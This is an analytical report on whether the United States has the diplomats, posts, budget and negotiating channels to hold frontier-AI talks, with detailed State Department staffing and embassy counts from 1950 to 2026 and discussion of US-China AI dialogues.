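# US diplomatic capacity for frontier AI: staff, posts, budget and official talks since the Cold War

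## What is diplomatic capacity, and what would AI diplomacy need?

Diplomacy is the work of managing relations between governments, mostly by talking. Officials negotiate agreements, pass messages, and report home on what other governments want. AI diplomacy is diplomacy about artificial intelligence. People sometimes use the same term for diplomats' use of AI tools such as translation software, which is a different thing.

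American companies lead the world in building the most capable AI models, but few American officials are assigned to negotiate with other governments about them. A common explanation is that the United States neglected its diplomacy after the Cold War and now spends only about one percent of the federal budget on it, so new subjects like AI get only what is left over. Testing that explanation requires understanding how American diplomacy works and what talks about AI would need from it.

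Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Because these models are general-purpose, one that can write software and answer biology questions for a legitimate user may also help someone break into a computer network or make a pathogen. Private companies build nearly all of these models, so the officials who negotiate about them often know less about them than the companies' engineers.

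### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats sort talks into "tracks" according to who takes part. In track 1, people with the authority to speak for their governments talk to each other, as US and Chinese officials did in 2026. That September, after meeting the Chinese vice premier in New York, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security (ABC News, *Bessent*, 2026). Days later, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a channel for such incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI) (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Both governments announced the channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

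Track 1.5 dialogues mix officials with outsiders, and the officials attend in a personal capacity. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, gives the China-U.S. Strategic Nuclear Dynamics Dialogue as its example. From 2004 to 2019, that dialogue brought together current and retired officials and think tank experts from both countries. Two research organisations ran it in turn.

Track 2 diplomacy involves only non-officials, such as scholars and former officials. In the best-known case, unofficial conversations between Israelis and Palestinians grew into official negotiations that led to the Oslo Accords of 1993.

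In practice the line between track 1.5 and track 2 is blurry, because Chinese scholars attend only with the Communist Party's permission and participants on both sides usually brief their governments afterwards. *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, a report by the charity Founders Pledge, which has funded several such dialogues, rarely uses the term "track 1.5" for this reason.

Track 1 is much more clearly defined, because only track 1 can commit a government. Under Article 7 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a person represents a state in concluding a treaty if they produce a document called "full powers", or if the practice of the states concerned shows that those states meant to treat the person as a representative. Commitments short of a treaty also need someone who can answer for the state, because an army has no reason to follow an agreement between two professors.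 In November 2026 Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent's account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Unofficial talks can still do a good deal. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP), which Congress founded, points out that officials in a track 1.5 meeting can float a "trial balloon" without fear that their comments will become public, and that these meetings can continue when official talks break down. Outsiders can also work on technical problems. During the Cold War, scientists in the Pugwash conferences, a long-running series of East-West meetings, proposed sealed "black box" seismic detectors to tell secret nuclear tests from earthquakes. Governments never used the boxes, but Founders Pledge credits the idea with helping to move deadlocked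 talks towards the Limited Test Ban Treaty. On AI, the Brookings Institution and a centre at Tsinghua University have used their own dialogue to reach a shared understanding of words like "autonomy". Before the Trump-Xi summit of May 2026, Kelly and Beall, two former American security officials, travelled to Shanghai and Beijing to look for common ground on the risk of losing control of AI, as they describe in *Ahead of Beijing*.

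An episode from 2020 shows both the use and the limits of these channels. Parts of the Chinese military apparently believed that an American attack in the South China Sea was imminent. A former US policymaker told Founders Pledge that Chinese officials first raised this fear in track 1.5 and track 2 dialogues, and that word of it then reached the Defense Department's leadership. General Mark Milley called his Chinese counterpart to say that no attack was coming. The claim about the dialogues rests on one person's memory, but it is plausible that outsiders passed on the fear and a serving general had to give the reassurance. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, made a similar point about AI in Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*. He called unofficial talks valuable and wanted them to continue, but saw "no substitute for direct government-to-government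 engagement".

### Who works for the State Department

The State Department employs most American diplomats, although other departments also negotiate, as the Treasury did in 2026. The State Department's career diplomats belong to the Foreign Service, whose members spend much of their working lives abroad and change jobs every few years. Most counts of "diplomats" refer to Foreign Service generalists, also called officers. They negotiate, report on politics and economics, decide on visas, speak to the local press and manage embassies. Foreign Service specialists, who include security agents, IT staff, doctors and nurses, keep the embassies running and safe.

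Civil Service staff work mainly in Washington and do not rotate abroad. They can stay with one subject for many years, which makes them important for technical work. Locally employed staff, most of them citizens of the host country, work at posts in jobs that range from driving and visa paperwork to political analysis. They often remain long after their American colleagues have moved on.

The number of American diplomats depends heavily on which staff are counted. The State Department personnel bureau's *GTM Fact Sheet* (2024) lists 8,488 generalists, 5,911 specialists, 12,831 civil servants and 50,703 locally employed staff at the end of September 2024. Generalists were about a tenth of the roughly 80,000 staff. These figures predate the departures of 2025. The Steady State's *Destroying American Diplomacy* cites an estimate by the diplomats' union that as many as one in four career diplomats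 left that year.

A post is an office abroad. An embassy sits in a capital and deals with the national government, usually under an ambassador. Consulates general and smaller consulates sit in other cities, where they issue visas, help American citizens and follow regional business and politics. Other posts are missions to international bodies such as the United Nations and NATO. The same State Department sheet lists 279 posts, 175 of them embassies. Thirty US government agencies operate overseas, so an embassy may also house Treasury or Pentagon staff.

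### The six parts of capacity

Diplomatic capacity is what a government can apply to a subject and keep applying. It differs from willingness, since a government with plenty of diplomats may prefer not to talk. Capacity has six parts: people, posts, money, technical knowledge, authority to negotiate, and continuity.

**People** here means officials whose job is to work on the subject and who have enough time to do it. Founders Pledge writes that in government the urgent crowds out the important, so an official who handles AI alongside five other subjects will get to it only when none of the others is urgent.

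**Posts** give a government people who already know whom to call. The Stimson Center's *Broken Pivot*, a study of American diplomacy in the Indo-Pacific, acknowledges that summits in the region have produced concrete agreements, but argues that too few diplomats are stationed there to do the daily work that makes relationships last.

**Money** pays for most other parts of diplomatic capacity, but the meetings themselves are cheap. One session of a track 2 dialogue usually costs between $100,000 and $300,000, judging by Founders Pledge's grants. Governments spend more on paying staff and keeping buildings open and secure between meetings.

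Both sides in a negotiation need **technical knowledge**. American and Chinese officials held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Helen Toner, who heads a Washington research centre on technology and security, said in a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin that the United States sent some of its best AI policy people, while China sent people who specialised in handling Americans and "knew almost nothing about AI". Toner gave this as an impression from the American side, and thought the meeting went neither terribly nor especially well. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* offers a kinder explanation, that Beijing treated the talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, while Washington treated them as a specialised channel for managing risk. A government can also draw on the knowledge of AI companies. Scott Singer (2026),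 of the Carnegie Endowment, recommends this but cautions that the companies have their own interests.

**Authority to negotiate** comes from rules as well as rank. When US officials are to conclude an agreement in a foreign capital, the State Department designates the negotiators and gives them instructions. The department's *Negotiation and Conclusion* (2006), a chapter of its internal manual, sets out the steps for treaties and other international agreements, known as the "Circular 175 procedure" after a departmental circular of 1955. Other agencies can negotiate, but under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) they generally may not conclude an international agreement without first consulting the Secretary of State. Treaties go to the Senate, and the Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 requires the Secretary to send Congress the text of other international agreements. A 2022 amendment extended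 this duty to certain non-binding instruments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments*. This matters for AI because governments may well start with political promises before they try anything legally binding.

**Continuity** means that the next meeting happens and that someone there remembers the last one. After Geneva, more than two years passed without official US-China talks on AI. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, the Chinese partner in the Brookings dialogue, called this gap remarkable given the pace of the technology. Talks can also lose continuity for reasons other than a shortage of staff. A veteran American diplomat writing in ChinaTalk's *how trump and xi can do ai safety* recalls that past efforts turned into airings of grievances, or that unrelated issues derailed them. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China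 AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, want a standing arrangement with regular meetings and a narrow scope, modelled partly on an existing US-China agreement on military safety at sea, so that the channels exist before a crisis.

### A question with a one-day deadline

Slow communication was a problem during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the Soviet ambassador in Washington had to hand urgent messages to a telegraph runner and hope that the runner went straight to the Western Union office. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline the next year. Christian Ruhl (2024) uses this example to argue for an AI equivalent in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*.

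But a hotline only delivers the question. Suppose a friendly government finds that someone has used a new American AI model to break into its hospitals' computers. Its foreign ministry asks the US embassy whether the model can do this without expert help and what the US government plans to do. Its cabinet meets in 24 hours to decide whether to block the American company's services.

If nobody at the embassy knows the ministry, the message may sit in a general inbox until the afternoon. If AI is nobody's job in Washington, the message goes from office to office, and the ministry hears "We'll get back to you on that", the answer that Policy Magazine's *Scowcroft Group Snapshot* advises Canadian officials to expect from a depleted American government. Even if the right person picks it up, someone still has to test the model, perhaps at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation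 (CAISI). Without testers, the government can only repeat what the company tells it. The testers may lack the computing budget to run the experiment that night, or they may finish it and find that no official with the power to share the result or promise any action will sign the reply before morning. If the two governments have never discussed what counts as a serious incident, they may spend the day doing so. Berkowitz noted that when the United States and China announced their channel, it was unclear which incidents would justify using it.

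Any one of these shortages is enough to miss the deadline, and a surplus elsewhere does not make up for it. Fifty more political officers, for example, cannot run the test. Funding can supply most of the missing parts over several years, but not a president's permission to answer. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* similarly argues that, in the real talks, an agreement between leaders yields "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, set thresholds, coordinate and authorise follow-through.

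### The explanation as five claims

Writers usually present the decline of US diplomacy as a single story. The Stimson Center (2024), a Washington think tank, wrote that US leaders have neglected diplomacy since the end of the Cold War. Bill Burns, a career diplomat who later ran the CIA, wrote that Washington "let its diplomatic muscles atrophy" (quoted in the Australian magazine Inside Story). Applied to AI, this story contains at least five separate claims, some of which could be true while others are false.

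1. *The United States has fewer diplomats and fewer posts than it had during the Cold War.* The answer may depend on which staff and which offices one counts, and on which year of the Cold War one picks.

2. *Diplomacy gets a smaller share of the federal budget than it did then.* Inside Story puts the fall in international affairs funding between 1985 and 2000 at almost half. Erath and Kirchner-Barney (2024), in *What If There Were No Diplomatic Solution?*, complain of "relative neglect" in the budget. An amount and a share are different measures, and the international affairs budget also includes foreign aid.

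3. *Official talks have declined.* USIP links the growth of unofficial dialogue to official diplomacy's trouble in resolving conflicts, and observes that peace agreements that formally end wars have become rarer since the 1990s. That concerns wars around the world, so it is at most indirect evidence about how often American officials negotiate.

4. *This decline is the reason AI diplomacy is thin.* Founders Pledge comes close to saying so when it describes track 2 as a "diplomatic subsidy", in which outsiders do work that the government lacks the resources to do. But underfunding is one item on its list of reasons. Others are missing expertise and the political cost of talking to an enemy, and a larger budget would not obviously cure the second of these.

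5. *More money would pay off.* The Hoover Institution's *American Diplomacy* (2025) calls reinvestment in the diplomatic corps essential to preserving American leadership. For AI, the claim needs more than proof of past cuts. It needs evidence that extra spending would supply whichever part of capacity is actually missing, and that the resulting talks would achieve something worth the cost.

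## Does the United States have fewer diplomats than in the Cold War?

By a simple headcount, the United States does not have fewer diplomats than in the Cold War. The State Department had 27,230 Foreign Service and Civil Service staff in September 2024, compared with 16,319 American staff in 1950, the largest Cold War figure in its official histories. It shrank by about 1,800 in the thirteen months after September 2024 but remained far larger than in 1950. The headcount is only a partial answer, though, because the American population has more than doubled since 1950, there are many more governments to deal with, and many of the added staff guard embassies or process visas.

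### The Cold War numbers

The State Department's American staff overseas grew from 840 in 1940 to 7,710 in 1950, according to the department's own *A Short History of the U.S. Department of State, 1781–1981* (Trask, 1981). The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Overseas Diplomatic Presence* (2019) describes the years after the Second World War as the greatest expansion ever of the American presence abroad.

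Overseas staff then fell by a fifth during the 1950s, and stood at just under 5,900 in both 1970 and 1980. *A History of the United States Department of State* (1996), a later work from the same State Department office, gives a rounded figure of 6,000 for both 1960 and 1988. For most of the Cold War, then, the United States had fewer diplomatic staff abroad than in 1950, and far fewer than it has now.

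How much the State Department's overseas staff has grown depends on the baseline year. The department had 9,513 American staff abroad in September 2024, 23 percent more than in 1950 and 62 percent more than in 1980.

The year 1950 was also unusual because the department had just absorbed what was left of several wartime information and propaganda agencies. In the early 1950s, the government moved that work to a separate US Information Agency. Some of the fall during the 1950s was therefore probably staff moving between agencies, not a loss of diplomats.

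Counts of officers alone are rarer. Trask gives a figure of 3,436 at the end of 1957, just after a reform had more than doubled the number by bringing many civil servants into the Foreign Service. In 2024 there were 8,488 generalists, about two and a half times as many.

Trask also reports what officials expected from the Foreign Service Act of 1980, which redrew the line between the two career systems: a Foreign Service of 6,850 and a domestic workforce of 3,800. By 2024 the Foreign Service was about twice that size, and the Civil Service more than three times the expected domestic workforce. The comparison is rough. The two expected figures add up to about 3,300 fewer people than Trask's table has for 1980, so the plan may have left out some kinds of staff. (The table has a smaller problem of its own, since the two parts of its 1980 row add up to 14,294 and the printed total is 13,962.)

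### Did the 1990s cuts remove a third of the staff?

Staff figures do not support the claim that the United States cut its diplomatic staff by a third after the Soviet collapse. A one-third cut to the 14,000 people employed in 1988 would have left about 9,300, but OpenTheBooks, an advocacy group that publishes data on government spending, lists 15,637 employees for 1998. Its categories may differ from the historians', but the difference would have to be very large to hide a cut of that size.

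William Slany, the department's historian, wrote the 1996 history during the cuts and complained about them, but did not mention such a loss of staff either. Slany's complaint was about money, and said the department's resources had fallen "by 50 percent" in ten years. Even this is hard to match with actual spending. In the OpenTheBooks series, the department's outlays doubled from $3.3 billion in 1985 to $6.8 billion in 1995, before adjusting for inflation, and then fell by a fifth by 1999. Slany presumably had a narrower measure in mind. The one-third figure may also have started as a claim about money and become a claim about people as others repeated it.

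Thin hiring in the 1990s could still have done damage that doesn't show up in a headcount. Marcia Bernicat, who ran the department's personnel bureau under President Biden, told Federal News Network that forty years of hiring "looks like a sine curve", and blamed uneven funding. People who join the Foreign Service at entry level have a career path of about twenty years and tend to stay, and about a third of them reach the senior ranks. A few years of thin hiring therefore leave too few experienced officers a decade or two later. Hiring a large class of beginners restores the total immediately but doesn't replace those experienced officers.

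### The hiring drives after 2001

Colin Powell, from 2001, and Hillary Clinton, from 2009, rebuilt the State Department's staff. The whole department grew from 19,495 people in 2000 to 24,040 in 2004, according to OpenTheBooks. Government Executive's *Global Workforce* (2006) put the Foreign Service alone at 11,242, and the State Department's *About the U.S. Department of State* put it at about 11,500 around 2009. The department's *Agency Snapshot* (2012) shows 13,630 by March 2012, an increase of roughly 2,100 in about three years.

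Much of the early growth went to dangerous places. Between June 2001 and summer 2006, the number of posts too risky for families doubled and the number of positions at those posts tripled, mainly because of Iraq and Afghanistan. A diplomat in Baghdad in 2006 added to the headcount but would have made little difference to other embassies.

Growth was slower after 2012. The State Department's *HR Fact Sheet* (2017) lists 13,873 Foreign Service staff. The number fell to 13,589 by September 2021, according to department data cited by the Partnership for Public Service (2025), a nonprofit that studies the federal workforce. The first Trump administration froze hiring between those two counts. By mid-2024 the department was again hiring at close to record rates, according to Government Executive's *State Dept. hopeful even a Trump administration would continue its hiring* (2024).

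The newest figures, for staff on board at the end of October 2025, come from the Congressional Research Service's *National Security, Department of State, and Related Programs* (2026).

| Date | Foreign Service | Civil Service | Americans at home | Americans abroad | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | – | – | 8,609 | 7,710 | Trask |
| 1960 | – | – | 7,116 | 6,178 | Trask |
| 1970 | – | – | 6,983 | 5,865 | Trask |
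| 1980 | – | – | 8,433 | 5,861 | Trask |
| 1988 | – | – | about 8,000 | about 6,000 | State Department |
| 2006 | 11,242 | – | – | 7,587 | Government Executive |
| March 2012 | 13,630 | 10,631 | – | – | *Agency Snapshot* |
| Sept 2017 | 13,873 | 10,647 | 15,034 | 9,486 | State Department |
| Sept 2021 | 13,589 | – | – | – | Partnership for Public Service |
| Sept 2024 | 14,399 | 12,831 | 17,717 | 9,513 | State Department |
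| Oct 2025 | 14,152 | 11,246 | – | – | Congressional Research Service |

In 2006, five years into the war in Afghanistan, the department still had slightly fewer Americans abroad than in 1950.

### Fewer diplomats for each American

Overseas staff rose from 7,710 in 1950 to 9,513 in 2024, so those who argue that US diplomatic staffing has declined usually adjust for population. As the population grew from about 151 million to about 340 million, overseas staff fell from about 51 to about 28 per million Americans, a drop of 45 percent.

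The number of diplomats per head did fall, but nearly all of the drop happened between 1950 and 1970, during the Cold War. The ratio has stayed between about 25 and 29 at every date in the table since then, and it was slightly higher in 2024 than in 1980. Any shortage of diplomats per head therefore already existed in 1972, when Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the first strategic arms agreements.

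It is also unclear why the number of diplomats should be divided by population. A larger population needs more passports and more help for citizens arrested or taken ill abroad, but it does not need more people to negotiate a treaty. India has about four times as many people as the United States, but that does not imply it needs four times as many diplomats.

The number of diplomats per foreign government is a better measure for embassy work, because the United States needs people to deal with each government. Trask counts 74 American diplomatic missions in 1950, before most of Africa became independent, and 133 in 1980. There were 175 embassies in 2024.

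| Year | Staff abroad | Per million Americans | Diplomatic missions | Staff per mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 7,710 | 51 | 74 | 104 |
| 1960 | 6,178 | 34 | 99 | 62 |
| 1970 | 5,865 | 29 | 117 | 50 |
| 1980 | 5,861 | 26 | 133 | 44 |
| 2017 | 9,486 | 29 | 170 | 56 |
| 2024 | 9,513 | 28 | 175 | 54 |

Staffing per mission fell by more than half between 1950 and 1980 and has partly recovered since, much the same pattern as with population. Small differences mean little, because these averages spread consulate staff over the embassies and the last two rows leave out missions to bodies like NATO.

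Workload would be the best divisor, but diplomatic work such as negotiation has no agreed unit of measurement. The department's work has certainly grown. By 1990 it had 30 bureaus, several of them for subjects such as terrorism, narcotics, refugees and the environment, which had barely existed as separate fields of diplomacy in 1950. Slany wrote that responsibilities had expanded since 1960 while staff grew little, and the figures support at least the claim about staff. Some of the work has also become easier, since officers no longer wait for a diplomatic pouch or type reports in triplicate. The department probably has fewer people for each subject it handles than it had in 1950. It is much less clear that this has got worse since 1991, because the staff has also grown a great deal since then.

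### Who is in the totals

Anyone comparing 1950 or 1980 with today runs into several changes in who counts.

The older tables sort people by where they work and the newer ones mostly by career system, so their categories do not match. Foreign Service members spend part of their careers in Washington, and in 2024 they outnumbered American staff abroad by nearly 4,900. Trask confuses Foreign Service members with staff overseas by giving the 5,861 people overseas in 1980 as the total for the Foreign Service "in all categories".

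Reforms also moved employees between the Civil Service and the Foreign Service without changing their jobs. The reform of the 1950s put civil servants into the Foreign Service. The 1980 act gave Civil Service status to Foreign Service employees who were not obliged to serve abroad.

The largest break in the staff counts came in 1999, when the State Department absorbed most of the Information Agency and all of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which had handled arms control negotiations. Both had been separate organisations, so their staff are missing from the Cold War counts from 1960 onwards but included after 1999. The Information Agency had about 7,500 employees in 1995, although its broadcasters stayed outside the department. OpenTheBooks reports that the department grew by nearly 3,900 people between 1998 and 2000, probably mostly because of the merger. A fair comparison of 1980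 with 2024 would add the two agencies' staff to the 1980 figure, which would make the growth look smaller.

Security and visa work account for some of the rest. After attacks on embassies in the early 1980s, Congress authorised a large programme to protect them, and the department has needed many security agents and engineers ever since. These staff count as specialists, a group that made up about two-fifths of the Foreign Service in 2024. Sources often miss this distinction. Government Executive in 2006 and the Partnership for Public Service both label the whole Foreign Service as "officers", which would have overstated the number of diplomats in 2024 by about 70 percent. Many of the officers themselves spend their days on visas. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department's main salary fund pays only about two-thirds of its career staff, and consular fees and security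 funds pay many of the others.

The number of locally employed staff has grown the most. The department had more than 9,000 foreign employees abroad in 1960 and 50,703 locally employed staff in 2024. The rules for counting them also changed, and contractors make the figures even harder to compare. In the mid-1990s GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, found that agencies did not have accurate data on their contract hires overseas. The best available estimate was that American agencies had 38,465 foreign contractors abroad in 1992.

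Finally, State Department counts do not include staff from other agencies who work from embassies, such as the departments of Commerce, Defense, Justice, Agriculture and Homeland Security. The State Department's security bureau protects more than 70,000 US government personnel overseas, many times the number of State's own American staff there. Most of these people do not negotiate, but a few do. For example, a Commerce official who spent all year discussing chip exports with a foreign ministry would not be included in a count of diplomats.

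These changes mean that the number of people who conduct diplomacy has grown, though by less than the totals. The number of officers alone has more than doubled since 1957.

### The losses of 2025 and 2026

In the spring of 2025 the State Department told Congress that it planned to cut up to 3,448 of its US-based staff, about 18 percent, CBS News reported from documents. On 11 July it sent layoff notices to 1,107 civil servants and 246 Foreign Service officers, all in domestic jobs, according to an Associated Press count carried by Fortune (2025). Defense One's *State Department lays off 1,350 employees* (2025) reports that officials put the full reduction at "nearly 3,000", including people who had left voluntarily or taken an incentive to go.

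The layoff notices gave Foreign Service officers 120 days of paid leave before they lost their jobs, but the department did not separate most of them until 5 May 2026, when more than 200 left. The American Foreign Service Association's *AFSA Statement on State Department Reductions in Force* (2026) identifies these as the layoffs announced the previous July, although AFGE, the union for the department's civil servants, called them "the latest round of cuts". Adding the May separations to the July figure would count the same people twice. AFGE also reported that about 20 civil servants lost their jobs on the same day.

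The most quoted figure is that one in four diplomats left in 2025. It comes from *At the Breaking Point*, published in December 2025 by the American Foreign Service Association. The association is both the professional body and the union of the Foreign Service, so it knows the workforce well but also has an interest in the argument. In a short version of the report for Congress, it attributes the figure to its own "calculations". Readers could easily mistake the figure for a result of the survey in the full report, but that survey covered people who still have their jobs, so it cannot show how many have left. Hansler, covering the report for CNN, introduced it as a survey of Foreign Service members and gave the 25 percent figure just after two of the survey's results.

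Neither version shows how the estimate was calculated. The report puts the Foreign Service at 17,000 people across six agencies, including USAID, the foreign aid agency, and the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America. The administration dismantled both in 2025, and the estimate includes people who had "seen their agencies dismantled". A quarter of 17,000 is about 4,250. In May 2026 CNN reported a separate estimate by the association that roughly 2,000 Foreign Service officers left the State Department during 2025. If both estimates are about right, more than half of the people counted as lost diplomats worked for other agencies, chiefly on aid and broadcasting. The loss for the State Department alone was about one in seven.

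One in seven is still a large share for one year. The association says fewer than 5 percent of the Foreign Service historically retired each year. David Kostelancik, who retired after 36 years, told CNN that the number choosing to leave was "just unprecedented". Former officials blamed a lack of ambassadorships and other senior jobs for career officers, who must leave if they are not promoted.

Official headcounts show a much smaller change, but they came late. As of 23 September 2025, the latest figures in the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State* (2025) were from September 2024, so people argued publicly about the layoffs without current numbers. The October 2025 figures put the Foreign Service at 14,152, down 247, or less than 2 percent. The Civil Service fell by 1,585, or 12 percent. The federal workforce as a whole fell by a similar percentage between September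 2024 and January 2026, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *The Federal Workforce One Year into the Trump Administration* (2026), which leaves out Foreign Service officers.

The association estimates that 2,000 people left the service during the year, but headcount fell by only 247. Timing explains part of the gap. The 246 officers with layoff notices were on paid leave at the end of October 2025 and still counted as staff. People who retired in November or December count towards the estimate for the year but had not yet left the headcount. The headcount comparison also starts in September 2024, so it includes everyone hired in the last months of the Biden administration. The department also kept hiring. About 99 new Foreign Service members were due to start on 22 September, about ten weeks after the layoffs, according to Government Executive (2025), and the department took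 on about 400 people during the fiscal year to handle work inherited from USAID. Together, these factors seem too small to explain the whole gap of 1,750, so the association's estimate may be somewhat high.

The Foreign Service was larger in October 2025 than in 2017 or 2021. The separations of May 2026 removed about 200 more people, and the administration's 2027 budget request assumes 14,156, almost no change. In *FY27 Appropriations Testimony* (Dinkelman, 2026), John Dinkelman, the association's president and normally a fierce critic, called the request for the department's main operating account "welcome recognition" of the workforce. The department mostly lost experience, because it replaced many of those who left with beginners, a change that headcounts don't show.

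The survey is better evidence about the people who stayed. Between 18 August and 12 September 2025, the association sent it to all 6,484 of its active-duty members in the four agencies that remained, and 2,102 (32 percent) replied. Nearly all worked for the State Department. Of these, 98 percent said morale had fallen, 61 percent said staff losses had made their workloads significantly heavier, and 46 percent said they had met new obstacles in negotiating with foreign counterparts. Nine percent said they planned to leave before the end of the year.

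These numbers probably overstate how far morale has fallen across the whole service. Fewer than half of Foreign Service members got the survey, two-thirds of those who got it did not answer, and angry people have more reason to fill in a union questionnaire. But even if every member who did not reply was content, the 98 percent of respondents who reported worse morale would still be nearly a third of the union's active-duty members.

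### Was the department bloated?

Secretary of State Marco Rubio defended the cuts by calling the department "bloated" and "bureaucratic". As examples, officials told Fox News that independent bureaus and offices each had their own executive director and personnel office, and that payments went out from more than sixty places. They also cited a programme that placed diplomats at universities to recruit students, which they considered a "cushy job" with no way to measure results. They said they had left alone the desks that follow individual countries such as China and Iran.

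The headcounts are better evidence for Rubio's case than these anecdotes. The department's American staff grew by 2,710 between 2017 and 2024, but only 27 of the additional people were abroad. Domestic staff roughly doubled between 1980 and 2024, also growing faster than overseas staff. A secretary could reasonably ask what the added staff in Washington were doing.

But growth in domestic staff doesn't prove waste. These staff issue passports, pay bills, investigate visa fraud and handle technical subjects that no single embassy could cover, and the public would notice if this work stopped. Some came from agencies that the department absorbed in 1999. The officials' examples show that some offices duplicated each other, but not how many of the 1,353 people who got notices were doing duplicate work.

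Critics objected to the choice of people as much as to the number. The American Academy of Diplomacy, a group of former ambassadors, called the layoffs "an act of vandalism" (Michigan Public, 2025). Thomas Shannon, an under secretary in the first Trump administration, said they were more than "trimming fat". According to the American Foreign Service Association, the department made the cuts without regard to merit and lost experts on the South China Sea and on chemical and biological weapons. The department responded, according to CNN's summary, that work on key issues continued in other offices.

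The critics have the stronger case on method. Foreign Service officers rotate, so one working in a Washington office marked for closure might have spent most of the previous decade in Asia and been due to go back. Dismissing people according to the job they held in July 2025 is a poor way to remove the least useful ones. Hiring beginners ten weeks later makes it harder to argue that the Foreign Service had too many people. The reorganisation also took up a good deal of management effort. In June 2026 Baker, the official running the inspector general's office, told senators that the reorganisation and the takeover of USAID's work had been the department's most significant staffing challenge, and that a compressed timetable had complicated the takeover (Baker 2026, *A Review of the President’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*).

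The department has lost specialists in a purge before. In the early 1950s, when its headcount was near its Cold War peak, Senator Joseph McCarthy's accusations of communist sympathies drove out some of its most experienced officers, notably its experts on East Asia. Slany argues that their absence was a significant part of the reason American leaders blundered ever deeper into Vietnam. That is one historian's judgement and can't be tested, but losing these officers would barely have changed the department's annual staff count.

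## Has the network of embassies and consulates shrunk?

The United States has more embassies than it had at any time in the Cold War, but only about half as many consulates as in 1950. Together they came to 263 posts in 2024, slightly more than at the end of the Cold War. The closures the Trump administration announced in 2026 would barely change the total. Vacancies are a bigger problem, because nearly half of all ambassadorships were vacant in October 2026.

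### Embassies replaced consulates

The State Department's historical counts end in 2010, and its staff fact sheet gives comparable figures for 2024. The first column includes legations, a lower-ranking kind of embassy that no longer exists.

| Year | Embassies and legations | Consulates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 74 | 179 | 253 |
| 1960 | 99 | 166 | 265 |
| 1970 | 117 | 122 | 239 |
| 1980 | 133 | 100 | 233 |
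| 1990 | 145 | 97 | 242 |
| 2000 | 161 | 82 | 243 |
| 2010 | 168 | 89 | 257 |
| 2024 | 175 | 88 | 263 |

Most of the new embassies are in new countries. The United States added 59 between 1950 and 1980, as European colonies became independent, and another 16 in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up. Some of these were existing offices with a new title. For example, the consulate general in Lagos became an embassy when Nigeria gained independence in 1960. Such conversions are one reason the number of consulates fell as the number of embassies rose.

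The government also closed many consulates outright, starting long before the Cold War. The number fell from 368 in 1920, when many were in ports and served American ships and merchants, to 264 in 1940. Faster travel and communication probably made many of them unnecessary. About nine-tenths of the decline since 1950 had happened by 1990, so neglect after the Cold War cannot explain much of it.

Closing a consulate usually reduces negotiating capacity less than closing an embassy does. Ordinary consulates deal almost exclusively with visas and passports, according to the Congressional Research Service, while consulates general have a wider mix of staff and often house other agencies. Of the 88 consulates of both kinds that remained in 2024, 77 were consulates general.

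The Lowy Institute's *Trump's State Department purge cuts deeper than in his first presidency* warns against reducing the American presence "to pre-Second World War levels". Returning to the 58 embassies and legations of 1940 would mean closing two-thirds of today's embassies, but the United States had 322 posts in all that year, many more than now.

### Why published totals differ

The State Department's total of 279 posts for 2024 consists of 263 embassies and consulates, six branch offices and ten missions to international bodies. The historical counts leave out the branch offices and missions, so comparing 279 with the 1990 count of 242 would exaggerate the growth.

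The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank that compares diplomatic networks, counted 271 American posts in 2024. Its count includes embassies, consulates and permanent missions to international organisations, according to *The new geography of global diplomacy*. Applying that rule to the State Department's list gives 273. The difference may be due to timing or to which small missions qualify.

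The totals also don't exactly match the number of countries. In 2024 the United States had diplomatic relations with 191 countries but had 175 embassies, and some ambassadors cover several countries at once.

### China's network is about the same size

The latest edition of the Lowy Institute's *Global Diplomacy Index* (2024) covers 66 countries and territories and ranks China first. China had 274 posts and the United States had 271, according to the South China Morning Post's *China narrowly ahead of US in global diplomatic presence*. In 2011 China was 23 posts behind.

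China caught up by opening posts, while the American total hardly moved, from 274 in 2017 to 273 in 2019 and 271 in 2024. China's lead of three posts is smaller than the differences between counts that use different rules.

China has more posts than the United States in East Asia (44 to 27), while the United States has more in North and Central America (40 to 24), according to the Lowy Institute (2024). Each country therefore has its largest lead close to home. Elsewhere they are nearly level, with China slightly ahead in Africa (60 to 56) and the United States in Europe (78 to 73). The published regional figures add up to 259 for each country, so China's overall lead comes entirely from posts not included in them.

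The index measures how widely a country has spread its diplomats, not how many it has or what they can do. It would give the American consulate in Nagoya, which had one American employee in 2026, the same weight as the embassy in Beijing.

### The closures of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the New York Times reported that the administration was considering closing 10 embassies and 17 consulates, about a tenth of the network, according to an internal State Department memo (Shen 2026, *US reportedly plans to close five foreign missions*).

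The department has announced far fewer closures since then. Early in 2026 it said it would permanently close its consulate in Peshawar, Pakistan. In late July it told Congress that it intended to close five more posts: the embassy in Grenada, the consulates in Nagoya and in Medan, Indonesia, a small office in Winnipeg, and a branch office in Douala, Cameroon. The law requires at least 45 days' notice, so the department could not close these five before mid-September.

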